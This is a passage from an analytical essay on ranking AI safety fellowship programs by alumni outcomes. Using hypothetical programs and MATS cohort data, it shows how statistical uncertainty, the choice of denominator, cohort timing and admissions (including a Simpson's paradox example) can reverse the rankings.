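Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the programs is probably real, so comparing the programs directly helps. Six of the 240 alumni of A and B have set agendas that others adopted. If those six were distributed at random among the 240, two or more would be from B about 26% of the time, so B's lead over A on adoption could easily be luck.

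B's lead on grants is much firmer. Scattering the 14 grant holders in the same way would put six or more in B only about 1.6% of the time, though an evaluator who checks five criteria has five chances to find a gap like that. Scattering the 22 team heads would put two or fewer in B about 25% of the time. So the reversal between grants and teams in the table is well supported only for grants.

More alumni would narrow the intervals, but slowly. If A and B each had five times as many alumni and their adoption rates stayed the same, the intervals would be 1.3% to 3.1% for A and 2.7% to 9.0% for B, which still overlap slightly. B would then have 200 alumni, more than many AI safety programs have.

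These calculations matter only for estimating how a program is likely to do in future. A count of how many leads came out of last year's cohort, such as B's two, needs no interval. The calculations also assume that alumni succeed or fail separately. If B's two people wrote one agenda together, their success was a single event, and the uncertainty is greater than the interval shows.

### A real reversal among MATS cohorts

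No program seems to have published counts of its leads under several rules. The closest available data are in 31 analyses of how MATS selects its fellows (MATS, 2026), but they are about other outcomes. One of the analyses divides respondents to the 2025 alumni survey by cohort.

It is unclear who wrote these analyses. They use applications and mentor evaluations that MATS holds, but they have no named author, are on a separate website and are sometimes written in the first person ("I"). A comment that a data problem was "Saved to project memory" suggests that an AI coding assistant did some of the work.

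The table combines the survey results with results from a publication tracker described in MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*. Cohort numbers ending in .1 appear to be extensions. A frontier lab is a company that develops the most advanced AI models.

| Cohort | Survey respondents | Published | Received funding | At a safety organization | At a frontier lab | Published, according to the tracker |
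|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10 | 70% | 90% | 90% | 80% | Not covered |
| 5.0 | 6 | 100% | 83% | 83% | 50% | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| 5.1 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| 6.0 | 11 | 64% | 45% | 100% | 91% | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| 6.1 | 12 | 83% | 83% | 100% | 67% | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| 7.0 | 10 | 70% | 30% | 100% | 80% | 19 of 27 (70%) |
| 7.1 | 20 | 75% | 30% | 90% | 70% | 37 of 46 (80%) |
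| 8.0 | 15 | 40% | 20% | 100% | 87% | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| 8.1 | 18 | 33% | 22% | 94% | 100% | 47 of 75 (63%) |

In the survey, cohort 8.1 ranks last on publications and joint first on jobs at frontier labs. Cohort 5.0 ranks joint first on publications and last on both kinds of employment. Ranking the cohorts by jobs at frontier labs instead of publications would therefore reverse the order of these two.

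The survey is poor evidence about the cohorts themselves. Replying was voluntary, the groups have between four and 20 people, and cohort 5.0's perfect publication record comes from six respondents. Anyone who left the funding question blank is counted as having received no funding. The definitions of the outcomes are missing, so it is hard to see how all 18 respondents from cohort 8.1 could be at frontier labs while only 17 were at safety organizations.

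MATS's written conclusions don't always match its numbers. MATS writes that 50% to 80% or more of respondents work at safety organizations, but no cohort in the table is below 83%. It also writes that respondents credited the program mainly with connections and a stronger résumé, but the most common answer was better research or technical skills, with 32 mentions, compared with 30 for résumés and 24 for connections.

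The figures for frontier labs are especially doubtful. Cohort 10.0 ran in summer 2026, and there are two main cohorts a year, so 8.0 would have been the summer 2025 cohort. Its members were still in the program or had only just finished when MATS ran the survey in the third quarter of that year. It is hard to believe that every respondent from the extension already had a job at a frontier lab.

Cohort 5.1 is probably the spring 2024 extension. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* found that most scholars had wanted to join a frontier lab, but it found no clear case of one who had planned to and had done so by December 2024. The four people from the cohort who answered the survey may all have joined one in the following months. But with so few responses, the survey may also have reached mostly those with good news.

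Cohort rankings depend heavily on the source. Among the eight cohorts that both the survey and the tracker cover, cohort 5.0 is joint first on publications in the survey but seventh in the tracker, while 8.1 rises from last to fifth. The tracker covers more people, and its figures date from 2026, so the recent cohorts had more time to publish.

How it assigns people to cohorts matters too. A fellow who stays for an extension counts only in the later cohort. In all four pairs, the extension has the higher publication rate, as expected, because fellows have to apply to stay, and those who stay get more time and mentorship. The 21 people left in cohort 8.0 are those who didn't continue. Together, 8.0 and 8.1 have 96 fellows, close to the 98 MATS reported for summer 2025. Of those 96, 57 (59%) have published, which is a fairer figure for that summer's program than 48% for 8.0 or 63% for 8.1.

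These measures don't show who chose the research questions, so they don't measure leadership. MATS's last published full alumni analysis is from 2024, and Kidd said in 2026 that MATS was working on an update.

### Who belongs in the denominator

A rate also depends on which alumni the evaluator divides by. Under the grant rule, people in jobs where nobody applies for grants are "not applicable". Suppose 150 of program A's 200 alumni have such jobs and none of B's or C's do. If the evaluator leaves those 150 out, A's rate is 8 out of 50, or 16%, compared with 15% for B and 11.3% for C. A moves from last to first, although its number of grant holders is the same.

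Sometimes the evaluator can't find people at all. The dataset of more than 600 alumni from nine fellowships relies on people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. It has 218 profiles from MATS, about 49% of the 446 fellows MATS claimed around the end of 2025. By the call for its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS counted 527 alumni, which would lower the coverage to 41%.

The missing alumni may well differ from the others. People who left the field may not mention a safety fellowship, and senior researchers may remove it from their profiles to avoid unwanted messages.

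The preliminary finding that about 80% of the alumni in the dataset still work in AI safety is hard to extend to all alumni, because the dataset has profiles for only 218 of the 446 from MATS. If 80% of those 218 (174 people) still work in the field, the share of all 446 could be from 39%, if none of the missing alumni do, to 90%, if all of them do.

In the dataset, 139 of 647 alumni (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, so a total for the field has to avoid counting them twice. The dataset isn't entirely consistent about this. Its figures for the nine programs add up to 665, only 18 more than the number of alumni, yet it includes 13 direct moves between the GovAI and ERA fellowships and nine between GovAI and IAPS. Some of those people must appear under only one of the programs they attended.

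Crediting each person to only one program can change the ranking. Suppose five of program B's alumni later attended A, and three of those five hold grants. If each person counts only for the latest program they attended, as in the MATS tracker, B is left with three grant holders among 35 alumni, or 8.6%, and falls behind C's 11.3%. A's figures don't change, because the five were already among its alumni.

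Counting each person under only one program would favor some programs over others. About 20% of the ERA alumni in the dataset did another fellowship afterwards, and 10% had done one before. At MATS, 7% did another afterwards and 15% had done one before. Counting only the latest program would therefore remove a larger share of ERA's alumni, while counting only the earliest would remove a larger share of MATS's. It seems best to count people under every program that trained them and to publish how many alumni the programs share.

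### Older cohorts have had more time

Program C has the highest share of alumni who supervise juniors, at 20% against A's 15%. But suppose half of A's 200 alumni graduated only a year ago, and four of them supervise juniors. Among the 100 who graduated at least two years ago, 26 do. If all of C's alumni also graduated at least two years ago, A leads by 26% to 20% when only alumni from that period are counted. A had a lower rate in the first comparison because it had recently expanded.

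In the publication tracker, 12 of 87 fellows (14%) from cohort 9.0 had published, compared with 62% from cohort 6.0, but cohort 6.0 had had about two years to publish and cohort 9.0 about six months. There is little sign in mentors' ratings that the fellows had become worse. According to MATS, the average ratings for cohorts 6.0, 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0 were between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, though different mentors may use the scale differently.

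MATS reported that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 worked in AI safety or security, and now gives 75% for those who graduated before 2026. The figure could have fallen without anyone leaving the field, because the later cut-off adds the 2025 graduates. Suppose 350 people graduated before 2025 and another 96 in 2025. If 80% of the older group still worked in the field and about 57% of the newer group did, the overall rate would be 75%. The rest of the newer group might have been looking for jobs or have gone back to a degree.

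Including or excluding one or two people can change a small count substantially. In its 2024 alumni analysis, MATS first listed five alumni who were working on AI capabilities (making AI more powerful). It later corrected this to three because the other two had not finished the program before the cut-off date. The correction reduced the count by 40% without a change in anyone's job, and counts of research leads will often be just as small.

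Giving every alumnus the same observation window removes the older cohorts' advantage, but the ranking then describes programs as they were two or three years ago. A funder could add a second table for newer cohorts with a shorter window, such as 12 months, as long as it compares them only with what older cohorts had achieved by the same point.

### People differ before they arrive

Programs with the same window can still have admitted very different people. Suppose that among the alumni of A and B, those who already had research experience when they arrived were much more likely to win grants:

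| Entrants | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| With research experience | 5 of 20 (25%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Without research experience | 3 of 180 (1.7%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| All | 8 of 200 (4%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |

B's overall rate is almost four times A's, yet A has a higher rate for both kinds of entrant. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it arises because three-quarters of B's entrants were experienced, compared with a tenth of A's. The groups are too small to conclude that A trains people better, but B's lead mostly reflects who it admitted. The earlier calculation correctly showed that luck was unlikely to explain the lead, but it couldn't rule out admissions as the cause.

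The MATS data contain some evidence that whether fellows publish after the program depends partly on their background. MATS built a model to predict this from information in their applications. When comparing a fellow who later published with one who didn't, the model gave the higher score to the one who published roughly 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort, compared with 50% for guessing. The groups were small, and the model was tested on the same people used to build it, which makes it look more accurate than it is. Still, the most useful predictor for the two most recent cohorts was the applicant's earlier publication record, so a program could raise its publication rate by admitting people who already publish.

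Cohorts can differ at entry even within one program. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that the number of applicants rose from 878 for cohort 7.0 to 2,210 for cohort 10.0. With about 120 places in the later cohort, MATS could choose roughly one applicant in 18. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* attributes changes in later outcomes partly to who applied. If more of cohort 10.0 become leads, either better applicants or better training could explain the increase.

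Comparing experienced entrants only with each other helps, but it doesn't account for unrecorded differences, such as how much someone wants to run a team. Applicants who narrowly missed admission are a better comparison group. For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and waitlisted about 63 more people. An evaluator could apply the same counting rule to both groups two years later.

Suppose 12 of the 120 admitted fellows (10%) and 3 of the 63 people on the waiting list (4.8%) became leads. If the fellows would have become leads at the waiting list's rate without MATS, about six of the 12 would have done so anyway, and MATS could take credit for the other six. But if the 15 leads were distributed at random among all 183 people, three or fewer would be from the waiting list about 17% of the time. Ruling out luck would take several cohorts. The waiting list is also a poor comparison for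 the strongest fellows, who were never close to being turned away and may include most of the future leads.
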